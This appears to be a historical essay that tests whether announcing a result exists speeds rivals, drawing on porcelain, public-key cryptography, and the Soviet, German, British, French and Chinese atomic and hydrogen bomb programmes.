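The concept behind porcelain was hard to find. Europeans had pieces of Chinese porcelain from the Middle Ages, and ships brought it in quantity from the sixteenth century. They could handle it and break it, which puts them on the top rung of the ladder of disclosure. From 1575 a workshop in Florence tried to make it for the Medici family, the city's rulers. Because porcelain lets light through, the workshop added glass to its clay and got a softer imitation.

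Real porcelain needs a particular white clay, together with minerals that melt and bind it at around 1,300°C. Europeans didn't make it until 1708, when a team in Saxony that included the alchemist Johann Friedrich Böttger worked out how. The factory at Meissen opened in 1710, about 135 years after the Florentines had started.

In *Stimulus Diffusion* (1940), the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber described cases in which one people takes the idea of something from another but has to work out the content for itself. One of his examples was porcelain. Europe's porcelain was a real invention, but it wasn't independent, because the Chinese example had set the goal.

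Another of Kroeber's examples is Sequoyah, a Cherokee silversmith who couldn't read English but knew that white people used marks to record speech. He spent about twelve years creating a way to write Cherokee. He first tried a separate sign for every word, but that didn't work, and he settled on about 85 signs for syllables.

Both cases show that people can be certain a result exists and still need years to find it. The news may still have mattered, since without it Sequoyah might never have begun. The porcelain case is also old. Few people were working on the problem, their chemistry and kilns were poor, and a modern laboratory could quickly identify the ingredients from a broken cup.

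### A proof without a method

In January 1970 James Ellis, of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that two people could in principle send each other secret messages without first sharing a secret key. People had generally assumed this was impossible. His proof relied on look-up tables far too large to build, so his colleagues knew such a system could exist but had no practical version. Their search for one took more than three years.

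Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician, joined GCHQ in September 1973. A colleague mentioned the problem to him, and he solved it in an evening. In his scheme, the receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product, N. The sender turns a message into a number M, multiplies M by itself until there are N copies of it in the product, divides by N and sends the remainder:

ciphertext = M^N mod N

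The receiver can reverse this easily with the two primes. For everyone else, reversing it appears to be as hard as finding them.

The Ellis case partly supports Galileo's side. Ellis had given his colleagues both the concept and a proof that it was feasible, yet they were stuck for almost four years. But they may have doubted that a practical version existed, because the proof relied on an impossibly large table. And someone with the right training, once told of the problem, solved it in an evening.

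How long a search takes therefore depends partly on who hears the news. Suppose one listener in a thousand has the background to see the answer quickly. If 50 people hear, the chance that at least one of them has that background is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5 percent, and with 5,000 listeners it rises to more than 99 percent. A public announcement can reach someone like Cocks much faster than a memo inside an agency.

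GCHQ kept even the existence of its result secret until 1997. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman independently published the general idea in 1976, and the following year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found a scheme almost the same as Cocks's. GCHQ's lead was only about three and a half years, so an announcement in 1973 couldn't have saved outsiders more time than that.

Factoring is a purer case, because a simple test can prove that a number has factors without finding any. If 91 were prime, dividing 2^90 by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. It actually leaves 64, so 91 must be a product of smaller numbers, but the calculation doesn't produce those numbers, 7 and 13. You can find them in seconds, but factoring a number hundreds of digits long can take an enormous search.

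In 1977 Rivest and his colleagues published a 129-digit number and offered $100 to anyone who could decode a message protected by it. Everybody knew from the start that the number was the product of two primes. Finding them took until 1994 and required a better algorithm and about 600 volunteers. Knowing that the factors existed didn't shorten the search. But Wiener's argument doesn't apply to this case, because there was never any doubt for an announcement to remove.

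### Where the positions part

A supporter of Wiener and a supporter of Galileo could agree about every one of these cases and still disagree about the next one. They would be disagreeing about four things:

- Whether doubt about feasibility was holding rivals back, as Wiener's fifty percent requires, or only a lack of money or materials.
- How much lies between existence and the concept. A report of a spectacle maker's device leaves few possibilities, while a porcelain cup suggests the wrong one.
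- Whether the announcement stays bare, and whether rivals believe it. These two pull against each other, because the details that make a claim convincing are often the ones that help people copy the result. Sarpi didn't act on a bare report, and the instrument that convinced him could also have shown Galileo how to build one.
- How cheap the remaining search is. If each attempt takes an evening and thousands of people can try, removing their doubt may be nearly the same as handing over the answer. If each attempt takes a factory and years of practice, most of the work is still ahead of them.

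## What rivals learned from the atomic bomb

Wiener built his argument around the atomic bomb, so the bomb is a fair test of it. If doubt about feasibility held rivals back, they should have doubted before August 1945 that a bomb could be built, and the news of Hiroshima should have changed what they did.

Few physicists doubted that a bomb was possible in principle. Ord reports that the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the American Robert Oppenheimer and Fermi all thought of a chain reaction within about a week of one another in early 1939, once they knew that uranium atoms could split. But they couldn't tell how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, and therefore whether any country could afford to separate it. A French estimate in May 1939 was 44 tons. Early in 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in England, put it at a pound or two, and the British government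 set up a committee, code-named MAUD, to investigate.

The committee reported in July 1941 that a bomb was possible. It estimated that a plant would cost $20 million, which was too low by a factor of more than 40. Nobody had a bomb yet, so the report couldn't reveal a result, but it was close to what Wiener thought rivals lacked, a credible statement that the problem had an answer. The American and Soviet governments both obtained the findings in 1941, and at first neither acted on them. In Washington, Lyman Briggs, who ran the American program, filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. The physicist Mark Oliphant had to fly over from Britain to find out why nobody had replied.

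### Moscow before and after Hiroshima

A Soviet spy in London passed on the MAUD findings in the autumn of 1941. The historian David Holloway, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview*, gives two reasons why the Soviet Union did not act on them. The German army was advancing on Moscow, so a weapon three years away was not urgent, and Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article about Holloway's history of the Soviet program, quotes a KGB officer who recalled Beria's fear that the enemy wanted to lure the country into spending heavily on "work which had no future".

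Soviet physicists had better grounds for belief. Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had already calculated, in a paper that went unpublished because of the war, that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium-235. But even good physicists could think a bomb was too far off to pursue. Vyacheslav Molotov, the minister who first oversaw the project, remembered the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa telling him that it was a matter for the future, not a weapon for this war. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that the general assumption had been much the same until secret reports of British and American work suggested otherwise.

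On September 28, 1942, after spies had reported that the United States, Britain and Germany were all working on a bomb, Stalin signed an order to find out whether one was possible. Ord counts this as a government scaling up because it had learned that the effort might succeed. The effort started very small. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) lists what Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, had to start with: a gram of radium, 20 kilograms of uranium, some metal, two lathes, 30,000 rubles, ten apartments and 500 square meters of space. Such limited resources could mean that Stalin didn't believe in the bomb, or that he did but could spare no more during the Battle of Stalingrad.

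The intelligence did convince Kurchatov. After reading the MAUD report in late 1942, he wrote that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought. It took longer to convince the people with the money. In September 1944, after going through another 3,000 pages of intelligence, he told Beria that the work abroad was on a scale never seen in the history of science and that the situation at home was "completely unsatisfactory" (*Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*, 1944). In the fuller text that Kovalchuk and her colleagues print, he blamed a shortage of raw materials, trouble with separating uranium, weak leadership and other organizations' failure to see how much the problem mattered. He didn't mention disbelief, but he might have thought it unwise to do so in a letter to Beria.

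As late as May 1945, Kurchatov and Beria asked Stalin for only about 400 more people. On August 20, two weeks after Hiroshima, a decree put a special committee in charge of the bomb project, and in January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to spare no expense. By 1951, according to official figures that Holloway cites, more than 600,000 people were working on the project in some way, about a third of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

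This is the strongest evidence in the record for Wiener's view. Kurchatov could judge thousands of pages of physics on their merits. Stalin and Beria couldn't, but a destroyed city was proof they could understand without knowing physics. An announcement may matter most to the people who control funding, even when their government's own scientists have believed for years that the result is possible.

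Other things changed in August 1945 besides the proof that a bomb was feasible. The war ended, which freed people and materials. Hiroshima also showed Soviet leaders what the bomb could do to the balance of power. According to Carnegie Quarterly, they hadn't grasped this before, even though Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for Moscow, had reported the coming test and the plan to use the bomb on Japan. Holloway thinks the American monopoly is what worried Stalin. If so, Hiroshima mainly raised the value he placed on a bomb, and quietly announcing a working device without using it might not have had the same effect.

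We can at least work out what Wiener's fifty percent would require here. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the news. Suppose that without the news Stalin would have waited some number of years, w, before starting the same four-year effort. The share of the time that the news removed is then

w ÷ (w + 4)

which reaches 50 percent only if w is four. Stalin would have had to leave the project at laboratory scale until the summer of 1949. That seems a long time, because Fuchs stayed at Los Alamos until August 1946 and was sending detailed designs. Even if the Americans had tested a bomb in secret and never used it, Moscow would probably have heard.

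### Missing names and unread papers

In 1940 the names of prominent American physicists and chemists began to disappear from the journals, and Soviet scientists concluded from this silence that the United States must be working on a bomb. Ord doubts that the Americans could realistically have avoided tipping them off.

In Song and Zhao's model, firms treat a rival's silence as a sign of failure. Soviet scientists sensibly drew the opposite conclusion from the Americans' silence, since physicists who make no progress on one problem usually go on publishing about another. But the names missing from the journals were evidence only that the Americans were trying to build a bomb. German physicists had similar evidence. Otto Hahn, who had discovered fission, could tell that Americans were interested from the scientific material his American collaborators sent him up to 1940, and a colleague of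 his knew of a man separating isotopes at General Electric. They still didn't expect the Americans to succeed during the war.

Some of the most useful facts were already in print, and rivals overlooked them. In 1940, Soviet physicists correctly reported in an American journal how well graphite works as a moderator. The Germans had measured this wrongly, never found their mistake, and had to rely on heavy water, which was much scarcer. Also in 1940, an American team published its discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. Soviet physicists found that paper only three years later, when spies' reports that plutonium could fuel a bomb gave them a reason to look.

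### The reactor lattice

The Soviet physicists who gave up on natural uranium in 1940 had calculated correctly and measured graphite correctly. Their only mistake was to assume the most obvious layout, an even mixture of uranium and moderator, and because of it their graphite measurements did not help them.

Fermi and Szilard saw the weakness of the even mixture in July 1939. They independently considered layers instead, and within days Szilard had thought of setting lumps of uranium in a lattice. So the idea wasn't especially hard to find for someone looking for it. The Soviet team went without it for about three years, until the spies' report about natural uranium in March 1943, because their own result had led them to stop looking.

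German physicists never had the clue that natural uranium could work in a reactor, but it might not have helped them. They had no enriched uranium and already planned to use natural uranium, mostly in layers, so they would have learned nothing new from it. They first tried a lattice in February 1945, which brought them very close to a working reactor a few weeks before Allied troops arrived. The clue saved the Soviet team about three years because it contradicted something they had concluded.

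The clue is hard to place on the ladder of disclosure. "They have a reactor" and "they have a reactor that runs on natural uranium" both state only that something exists, but the second is about a narrower result. A team that wants to reveal only existence can therefore give away a good deal by how it describes what exists.

### How much of the intelligence was bare existence

Ord lists eight major pieces of information that Soviet spies obtained. Most of them belong well above the bottom of the ladder.

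| When | What Moscow learned | Rung |
|---|---|---|
| September 1941 | A summary of the MAUD report | Concept, with figures |
| Early 1942 | The United States, Britain and Germany were all working on a bomb | Existence of an effort, not a result |
| March 1943 | Reactors could run on natural uranium | Existence of a narrower result |
| March 1943 | Reactors would make plutonium, which could fuel a bomb | Concept |
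| February 1945 | The Americans and the British were buying up the world's uranium | None: it concerned their intentions |
| March 1945 | A new technique for setting off a bomb could be useful | Concept |
| September 1945 | Details of important components | Method |
| October 1945 | A very detailed description of the plutonium bomb | Method |

Only two of the eight come close to revealing just that a result exists, and both arrived years before anyone had a bomb. One Soviet estimate put all the intelligence at 10,000 typewritten pages. Kurchatov couldn't tell his colleagues where any of it came from, so he presented the ideas as promising lines of research, and they checked them.

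Estimates of how much time all this saved vary. Kovalchuk and her colleagues, who work at the Kurchatov Institute and may be inclined to credit its scientists, say about a year. Ord gives one to two years as the usual range. According to the article on Holloway's book, the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, which implies a saving of two or three years. The historian Richard Rhodes settled on two years. According to Ord, his main reason was that Moscow heard about the concept of using plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945.

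These figures compare the real Soviet program with a hypothetical one that had no spies but still heard the news of Hiroshima, so none of them measures how much that news helped.

Materials could matter as much as secrets. In 1945 Khariton and a colleague found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Kurchatov estimated that this brought forward the first Soviet reactor by a year, which matches the lowest estimate of the time saved by the entire espionage effort. When the war ended, the Soviet Union didn't know where it would get uranium for a bomb program. According to an undated top-secret assessment in History Commons, the main limits on the Soviet program would be uranium and the building of large plants, and learning about French laboratory work would help with neither.

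### An evening at Farm Hall

Germany fits Wiener's description of a doubtful rival much better. Gottstein writes that by 1941 Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist, had concluded that a bomb was feasible in principle but would take many years. Heisenberg thought it was beyond Germany's means in wartime and probably beyond its enemies' means too. In June 1942 the physicists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that building one would take at least three to five years with the resources they had, and the government dropped the idea.

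Three years later the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house with hidden microphones. The recordings captured what they said on August 6, 1945, as they learned of Hiroshima. They are printed in part in German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*.

At first the bare news of the bomb didn't convince them, though they were among the people in the world best qualified to judge it. Heisenberg asked whether the announcement had used the word "uranium". When the others said no, he decided that the bomb had nothing to do with atoms and suggested that some American dilettante was bluffing. Hahn said that he hadn't expected such a thing for another twenty years.

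The German scientists accepted the news after the official announcement at nine o'clock, and immediately began trying to work out how the Americans had made the bomb. The physical chemist Paul Harteck guessed that they had used either huge numbers of mass spectrographs, machines that sort atoms by weight, or a process driven by light. His colleague Karl Wirtz suggested light or diffusion. Heisenberg thought mass spectrographs were plausible because 180,000 people had worked on the project. The two main American methods were mass spectrographs and diffusion, not the light-driven process.

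That same evening, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a younger colleague of Heisenberg's, made the point Wiener would later make. He said that if the bomb was easy and the Allies knew it, they must also know that "we will soon find out how to do it".

Later that night, Hahn asked Heisenberg how much uranium-235 a bomb needed. Heisenberg had once told him 50 kilograms, but earlier that evening he had spoken of tons. He now did a rough calculation and got about a ton. Bernstein and Cassidy show in *Bomb Apologetics* that both his reasoning and his arithmetic were confused. Heisenberg admitted that he had never worked the figure out, because "I never believed one could get pure '235'".

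This is a very direct statement that doubt about feasibility stopped someone from doing the work. It is also fairly credible, because it embarrassed him and he thought he was speaking privately. The detainees' other explanations deserve less trust. Over the following days they developed the story that they had never wanted to build a bomb. Heisenberg said on August 6 that about a year earlier he had told a German official, "with complete conviction", that an American bomb wasn't possible. But the next day he said he had told an SS officer in July 1944 that it was absolutely possible.

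By August 14, about a week after the news of the bomb, Heisenberg had thought the problem through and gave his fellow detainees a lecture outlining a proper calculation. Bernstein and Cassidy find no convincing evidence that he had ever done it before. The improvement wasn't all due to learning that the bomb existed. He also had five years of related work behind him, plenty of free time, and the newspapers, which the detainees read eagerly, but he can hardly have needed information from a spy.

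He produced only a calculation that week. He would still have had to ask the German government for the factories, and he said that in 1942 he and his colleagues wouldn't have had the "moral courage" to recommend employing 120,000 men. The physicist Erich Bagge thought that if Germany had spent ten billion marks and failed, the physicists would have been executed. They might have asked if they had known in 1942 that the money wouldn't be wasted, but they learned this only after Germany had surrendered.

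### The Smyth Report and its missing sentence

For six days after Hiroshima, governments without spies knew only that the atomic bomb existed. Then, on August 12, the United States published a history of the bomb's development, the Smyth Report. Wellerstein (2017), who studied the report's origins in *The Smyth Report*, knows of no other case in which a government released a history of a secret weapon within days of first using it. Some of the report's sponsors wanted citizens to know enough to make decisions about atomic energy. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, feared endless leaks unless the hundreds of thousands of people who had worked on the bomb knew exactly what they could talk about. The British thought the report gave away too much and agreed to its release only under pressure.

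The security rules allowed material that was already known, that was fairly obvious, or that had "no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs". The chapter on gaseous diffusion, for example, explains the physics but leaves out nearly everything about making a plant work. But the report named the methods that had succeeded, including the main ways of separating uranium and the use of reactors to make plutonium. A country starting from nothing could use the report to avoid dead ends, which it couldn't do if it knew only that the bomb existed. Ord thinks the report would have greatly helped many programs. It was less useful to the Soviet program, which mostly used it to confirm what its spies had sent.

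The Smyth Report accidentally gave Soviet readers one new piece of information. Its first version contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which fission products absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. This was one of the details the editors had meant to keep secret, so they removed it from the second version. Within a few months, Soviet readers had compared the two versions sentence by sentence, found the gap, and realized that the problem was important to the Americans. They might have paid little attention to the sentence if the editors had left it in.

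### The Nth Country Experiment

In the Livermore experiment, young physicists designed a bomb from public sources. This is the nearest thing to a controlled test of whether people can rederive a secret result. The laboratory wanted to know what any further country, the "Nth", could do without access to secrets. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the material the US government has released about the experiment.

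David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates, began in the spring of 1964. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. Their task was to produce a credible design for a bomb powerful enough to affect a small nation's foreign relations. They could use open literature and unclassified computing help. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint through facial expressions. The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took three years and about three person-years of effort. It ended in April 1967 with a hypothetical test.

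Livermore counted the experiment as a success. The physicist who edited its report, James Frank, told the participants that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. The grounds for that verdict are still secret, and Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, doubts that the released pages support it. According to surviving fragments of an internal critique, Livermore's own calculations differed from some of the team's numbers, and the team's confidence in the size of the explosion seemed unwarranted. Wellerstein concludes that there is no evidence either way on whether the design would have worked. Frank didn't think that just any three physicists could have done it.

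The participants named two advantages they had over the wartime staff of Los Alamos. They knew that a bomb could be built, and they had two decades of new publications on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors. The experiment didn't separate the effects of the two. Livermore could have removed most of the second advantage by limiting a second team's reading to what was in print before August 6, 1945, but it couldn't have removed the first, because every physicist had heard of Hiroshima by 1964.

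The experiment also left out most of the expense. Its report estimated that plants to produce the plutonium would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year to run with several hundred staff.

### Wiener's "few years"

Wiener expected that, once people knew a bomb was possible, able scientists anywhere could build one within a few years. Ord's dates for the next four countries to test one provide a rough check on that prediction.

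| Country | First test | Years after Hiroshima | Help beyond knowing that a bomb existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 4 | Designs from spies, the Smyth Report |
| Britain | 1952 | 7 | Scientists who had worked on the American bomb, the Smyth Report |
| France | 1960 | 15 | The Smyth Report |
| China | 1964 | 19 | The Smyth Report, Soviet technical aid in the 1950s |

Four years certainly counts as a few, and seven might. But Wiener's book came out in 1950, after the Soviet test, so his guess doesn't count as a prediction of that test. It was still much better than the guess of Wirtz and von Weizsäcker, who agreed at Farm Hall that the Russians would need at least ten years.

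The French and Chinese dates are weaker evidence against Wiener than they seem, because they partly reflect late starts. The People's Republic of China was founded in 1949, and its leaders decided to build a bomb only in 1955, nine years before their first test. Wiener was also writing about what scientists could do, and many countries that could have built a bomb chose not to. In 1963 President Kennedy warned of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but that didn't happen.

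Britain is the most informative of the four. Its government had decided in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and its scientists had helped to make one, so it already knew before Hiroshima that a bomb could be built. It still needed seven years after the war to build its own. If the work took a capable country roughly that long, the news alone would have halved a rival's time only if doubt would otherwise have delayed it by another seven years.

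All four countries heard about Hiroshima at about the same time, so the news can't explain why one of them took four years to build a bomb and another took nineteen. Political will, money, uranium and outside help have to account for the difference. This is a further difficulty for the view that revealing a result exists gives most of it away, but it doesn't rule that view out, because the dates could be just as spread out even if the news had saved every country a great deal of time.

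### What the archives could settle

Measuring how much the news of the bomb helped rivals would require two countries with equal talent and ambition, only one of which had heard it. After August 1945 every government knew. Before then there was no bomb to hear about, and the one rival that followed American progress closely did so through spies, who sent far more than the news that a result existed. Germany and the Soviet Union are also poor tests of whether the news changed what a country did. Germany couldn't act on it, even though its leading physicist had doubts that the news could settle. The Soviet Union was able to act, but its scientific director was already convinced that a bomb could be built.

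Archives could still help answer this question. The most useful documents would come from a country that had capable physicists but no spies in the American project. They would be the estimates its scientists gave the government, shortly before and after August 6, of how long a bomb would take to build, along with their reasons. If the estimate fell from twenty years to five before the Smyth Report arrived, the change would be due to the announcement. Laboratory notebooks from the same weeks could show whether anyone returned to an approach they had abandoned.

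In May 1945, Beria and Kurchatov asked for a few hundred people rather than an industry, and a record of their reasoning would help explain why the Soviet project expanded so much after Hiroshima. If Beria still suspected an American hoax that spring, Hiroshima removed a real doubt, and Wiener's explanation holds for the largest expansion of any rival program. But Beria had taken over the project months earlier and was by then helping to ask for more staff, which suggests he may already have believed in it. In that case, the project was held back by the war, a lack of uranium, or Stalin not yet wanting a bomb badly enough.

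## The hydrogen bomb and the Progressive case

The history of the atomic bomb can't show how far a rival gets when it knows only that a result exists, because spies told Moscow much more than that. The hydrogen bomb is a better test, because its existence was public from the early 1950s while its concept stayed officially secret until September 1980. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) quotes the one-sentence description that the US Department of Energy declassified that month: radiation from a fission explosive can transfer energy "to compress and ignite a physically-separate component containing thermonuclear fuel". Because the fission and fusion parts are separate, designers call this a two-stage bomb. Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam came up with the design at Los Alamos in early 1951, and the United States tested it on November 1, 1952, in a device called Mike.

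The Americans had already spent years on a different design, now known as the classical Super. Teller had favored it since 1942, and the country was still committed to it when, in January 1950, President Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb to continue. Within months, calculations by Ulam, Fermi and their colleague Cornelius Everett showed that this design almost certainly wouldn't work. Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos during the war, wrote in a secret 1952 history of the program that every important point of the 1946 plan had been wrong, that the successful design "came about by a series of accidents", and that the calculations would have led nearly every scientist to give up.

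Late 1950 was therefore the time when news of a rival's success could have helped the Americans. Their existing design was failing, and they had no proof that any design would work. They continued without such news, which is slight evidence against Wiener's view, although they were also under a presidential order to continue.

### How Moscow used the news

Several public statements about hydrogen bombs reached the Soviet Union, and we can follow what it did after each. The first came in October 1945, when the London *Times* reported a speech by Mark Oliphant, the physicist who had flown to Washington to ask about the MAUD report. He said it was now possible to build a bomb a hundred times as powerful as those used on Japan. Physics Today (1996) says this news was bound to unnerve the directors of the Soviet project. But nobody had such a bomb, and the Soviet government didn't order one.

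The Soviet government didn't order a hydrogen bomb in 1948 either, after Klaus Fuchs had sent documents about the American work. Goncharov writes in *The Race Accelerates* that it asked its scientists only to check whether such a bomb was feasible, and put off any further decision until Truman's announcement on January 31, 1950. Less than four weeks later, it ordered them to build one. Truman had revealed an effort, not a result, and the design behind that effort was about to fail. The first Soviet atomic bomb test, five months before Truman's announcement, may also have influenced the timing, since a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off.

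Soviet scientists pursued two designs. The Tube was their version of the classical Super. The Layer Cake was a single-stage bomb that worked but was hard to make much more powerful. After the Americans tested Mike, Lavrenti Beria told the physicists to make every effort to finish the Layer Cake, because reports suggested that the Americans had tested a device of the same type. The reports were wrong, so the news that a hydrogen bomb existed made the Soviet team work harder on a design unlike the one that had succeeded.

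The Layer Cake exploded in August 1953 with about 20 times the power of the Nagasaki bomb. That success led the government to order a larger single-stage version in November, a year after Mike. Goncharov says this order sidetracked the theorists, and they never tested the larger bomb.

By January 1954 the Soviet physicists had given up on the Tube. Yakov Zeldovich and Andrei Sakharov had also sketched a two-stage bomb, but they hadn't realized that radiation could do the compressing, and they expected so much difficulty that they had little enthusiasm for it. On March 1, in the Bravo test, the Americans set off a far more powerful bomb than any the Soviet Union had. Goncharov writes that it was finally clear that an effective technique existed. It couldn't be the Tube or a single-stage bomb, so it had to have two stages. The team worked out the role of radiation in March and April, and tested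 its own two-stage bomb on November 22, 1955.

This is a very good example of Wiener's point, but the conditions were unusual. The Soviet physicists had ruled out the main alternatives themselves, and they already had most of the answer in work they had set aside. They also knew a performance figure, the rough size of the explosion, without which they could have gone on supposing that the Americans had a good Layer Cake. When they heard about Mike 16 months earlier, they had ruled out much less, and the news did not lead them to a useful approach.

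Goncharov worked on the 1955 bomb, and he admits that the discovery happened too fast for anyone to write down who had thought of what. The link between Bravo and the idea is therefore partly his reconstruction. But the dates of the January sketch and the decision to drop the Tube come from documents, and they show that the idea of two stages came before Bravo, which then gave the designers a reason to believe in it.

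Besides the classical Super, Fuchs had sent the Soviets plans that used radiation to compress part of the fuel. The Soviet designers thought this arrangement more complicated than the alternatives, so they kept it as a backup and didn't analyze it. For about six years they had part of the successful concept and didn't recognize it, because nobody had told them which part mattered.

### Fallout and spies

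Hirsch and Mathews think the tests gave the concept away. A hydrogen bomb that explodes in the atmosphere scatters debris over much of the world, and a good laboratory can tell from the debris that the fuel was under extreme compression. Bethe called this the "key to the whole business". He told Hirsch and Mathews that debris from the Mike test could definitely have helped the Soviet scientists, and that he would expect them to take about three years to use it.

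Some American officials had worried about this beforehand. Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime science, urged the secretary of state to postpone the Mike test. He was sure it would help the Soviet program because he had headed the panel that reviewed American findings on the first Soviet atomic test. Debris from that test had shown what type of bomb it was and how it was built.

A test therefore discloses much more than a claim that a bomb exists. Even if a country keeps its design secret, the test scatters debris from the bomb over a wide area, where other countries can collect samples.

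Later evidence mostly contradicts Hirsch and Mathews on the Soviet Union. The Soviet government ordered a bigger single-stage bomb a year after Mike, which it would hardly have done if debris from the test had shown its scientists how the American bomb worked. Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that he and a colleague collected fresh snow after an American test, hoping to find something in it, but a chemist absentmindedly poured the sample down the drain. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, add that even after Soviet scientists had their own two-stage design, they weren't sure the American bombs worked the same way. They would have been sure if they had learned the design from American fallout.

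Debris from Bravo is harder to rule out, since the discovery followed that test within weeks. Goncharov says the team reinterpreted all the available information, but he doesn't say what that information was.

The other possible explanation is a spy. A 2009 book, *The Nuclear Express*, claimed that someone at Los Alamos gave Moscow the secret. Historians found the case sketchy but worth investigating, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Did a spy at Los Alamos give Soviets the H-bomb?* (2009). Wellerstein and Geist reply that the declassified Soviet documents contain no sign of such help. They also suggest that the security services would have gladly taken credit for the bomb to discredit Sakharov, who became a famous dissident. This second argument is weaker than the documentary evidence, since intelligence agencies often have reasons to protect a source long afterward.

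### Britain, China and France

The evidence that fallout helped is stronger in Britain's case. Bethe said that British scientists told him in 1960 that they had got the idea from debris of the 1955 Soviet test, which the Americans had given them to get their opinion. This is secondhand, and Bethe was recalling it almost 30 years later, but he had no obvious reason to invent it. However, *The spark of the Super* (Chadwick 2026) describes British progress as independent. British scientists had also taken part in some American tests in 1954 and may have picked up clues there.

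Whatever the source, the British had a long way to go, since they knew little about fusion in 1954. According to History Hit's *Operation Grapple*, the prime minister, Anthony Eden, approved a fallback plan in 1955. If they made too little progress, they would set off an enormous fission bomb and hope that onlookers took it for a hydrogen bomb. News that a result exists can thus be false, and a rival who believes a bluff may spend a fortune because of it. Britain's first tests in the spring of 1957 fell short of a megaton, the power of a million tons of TNT, but a two-stage bomb passed that mark in November.

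Bethe said he could not explain how China got the hydrogen bomb so quickly. Chinese accounts credit a group under the physicist Yu Min, which found the key idea in the autumn of 1965 after other approaches had disappointed. China tested the resulting bomb in June 1967.

France tested an atomic bomb four years before China did but got the hydrogen bomb after China. Bethe pointed out that the French received no debris from the Americans and at first collected it only on the ground. According to Pierre Billaud, a physicist who worked on the French bomb, his colleague Michel Carayol proposed the right idea in April 1967, but the laboratory didn't rally behind it. Billaud also said that in September, William Cook, who had managed the British hydrogen bomb program, gave a French military attaché in London a description that matched Carayol's idea. France tested a two-stage bomb in August 1968.

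The story of the hint comes mainly from French recollections. If it is true, the hint added little to what the French already had on paper, but it helped them choose which of their own ideas to pursue.

| Country | First fission test | First two-stage test above a megaton | Years between the two | Years after Mike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7.3 | – |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
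| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2.7 | 14.6 |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8.5 | 15.8 |

France and China both had public proof that hydrogen bombs worked before they tested any nuclear bomb, yet France took three times as long as China to get from fission to fusion. Knowing that a hydrogen bomb was possible therefore didn't by itself determine how quickly a country built one.

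The time from concept to test varied much less. It was about 20 months in the United States and the Soviet Union, about 16 in France and, if the Chinese accounts are right, about 20 in China. Britain's date for the concept is too uncertain to include. The Soviet Union took 69 months from the order of February 1950 to the test of November 1955, and about 49 of those had passed before it had the full concept. If it had been given the concept on the first day and had still needed 20 months to reach a test, it would have saved 49 of the 69 months, or 71 percent. That is an upper limit, because during those 49 months the Soviet Union was also producing special materials and learning from the Layer Cake, and it would have needed some of that work anyway.

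A country that already had fission bombs could therefore save most of the time needed to develop a hydrogen bomb by learning the concept behind it. Learning only that the bomb existed saved much less time, except for people who had almost found the concept already.

### How Howard Morland assembled his article

In 1978 Howard Morland, a freelance writer who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, set out to discover the concept behind the hydrogen bomb for himself. Morland (2005) recalls wanting a model bomb that he could open in front of audiences. In January he asked a physics seminar at the University of Alabama whether anyone knew the secret, and a student gave a partly correct answer. He then looked up the hydrogen bomb in two encyclopedias. One article was by Teller and included a simple drawing by someone else. The other was by Ralph Lapp, who had published more on the subject than anyone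 but didn't know the secret.

That spring *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, gave him an assignment and $500 for travel. He toured six of the seven factories that made parts for hydrogen bombs and learned a lot about them, but not which parts they made. He also interviewed five eminent scientists and experts, but each either didn't know the secret or didn't want to help. A former weapons laboratory director had told one of them, the physicist Philip Morrison, that Morrison could work it out if he thought about it for a year. Another, George Rathjens of MIT, had for years challenged his graduate students in political science to find it, but none had succeeded.

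In November Morland interviewed a Manhattan Project veteran at Los Alamos and asked him to add some detail to the drawing from Teller's article. The man pointed to a gap and mentioned something that would have to go there. Morland says he then suddenly understood the rest. By December he had a drawing good enough to publish, less than a year after he started.

Morland wasn't a physicist, and his rederivation is impressive, but he didn't rely on reading alone. The decisive help came from a man with experience inside the weapons program, who may not have realized what he was giving away. Morland also later found out that he had got several things wrong.

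### The government sues

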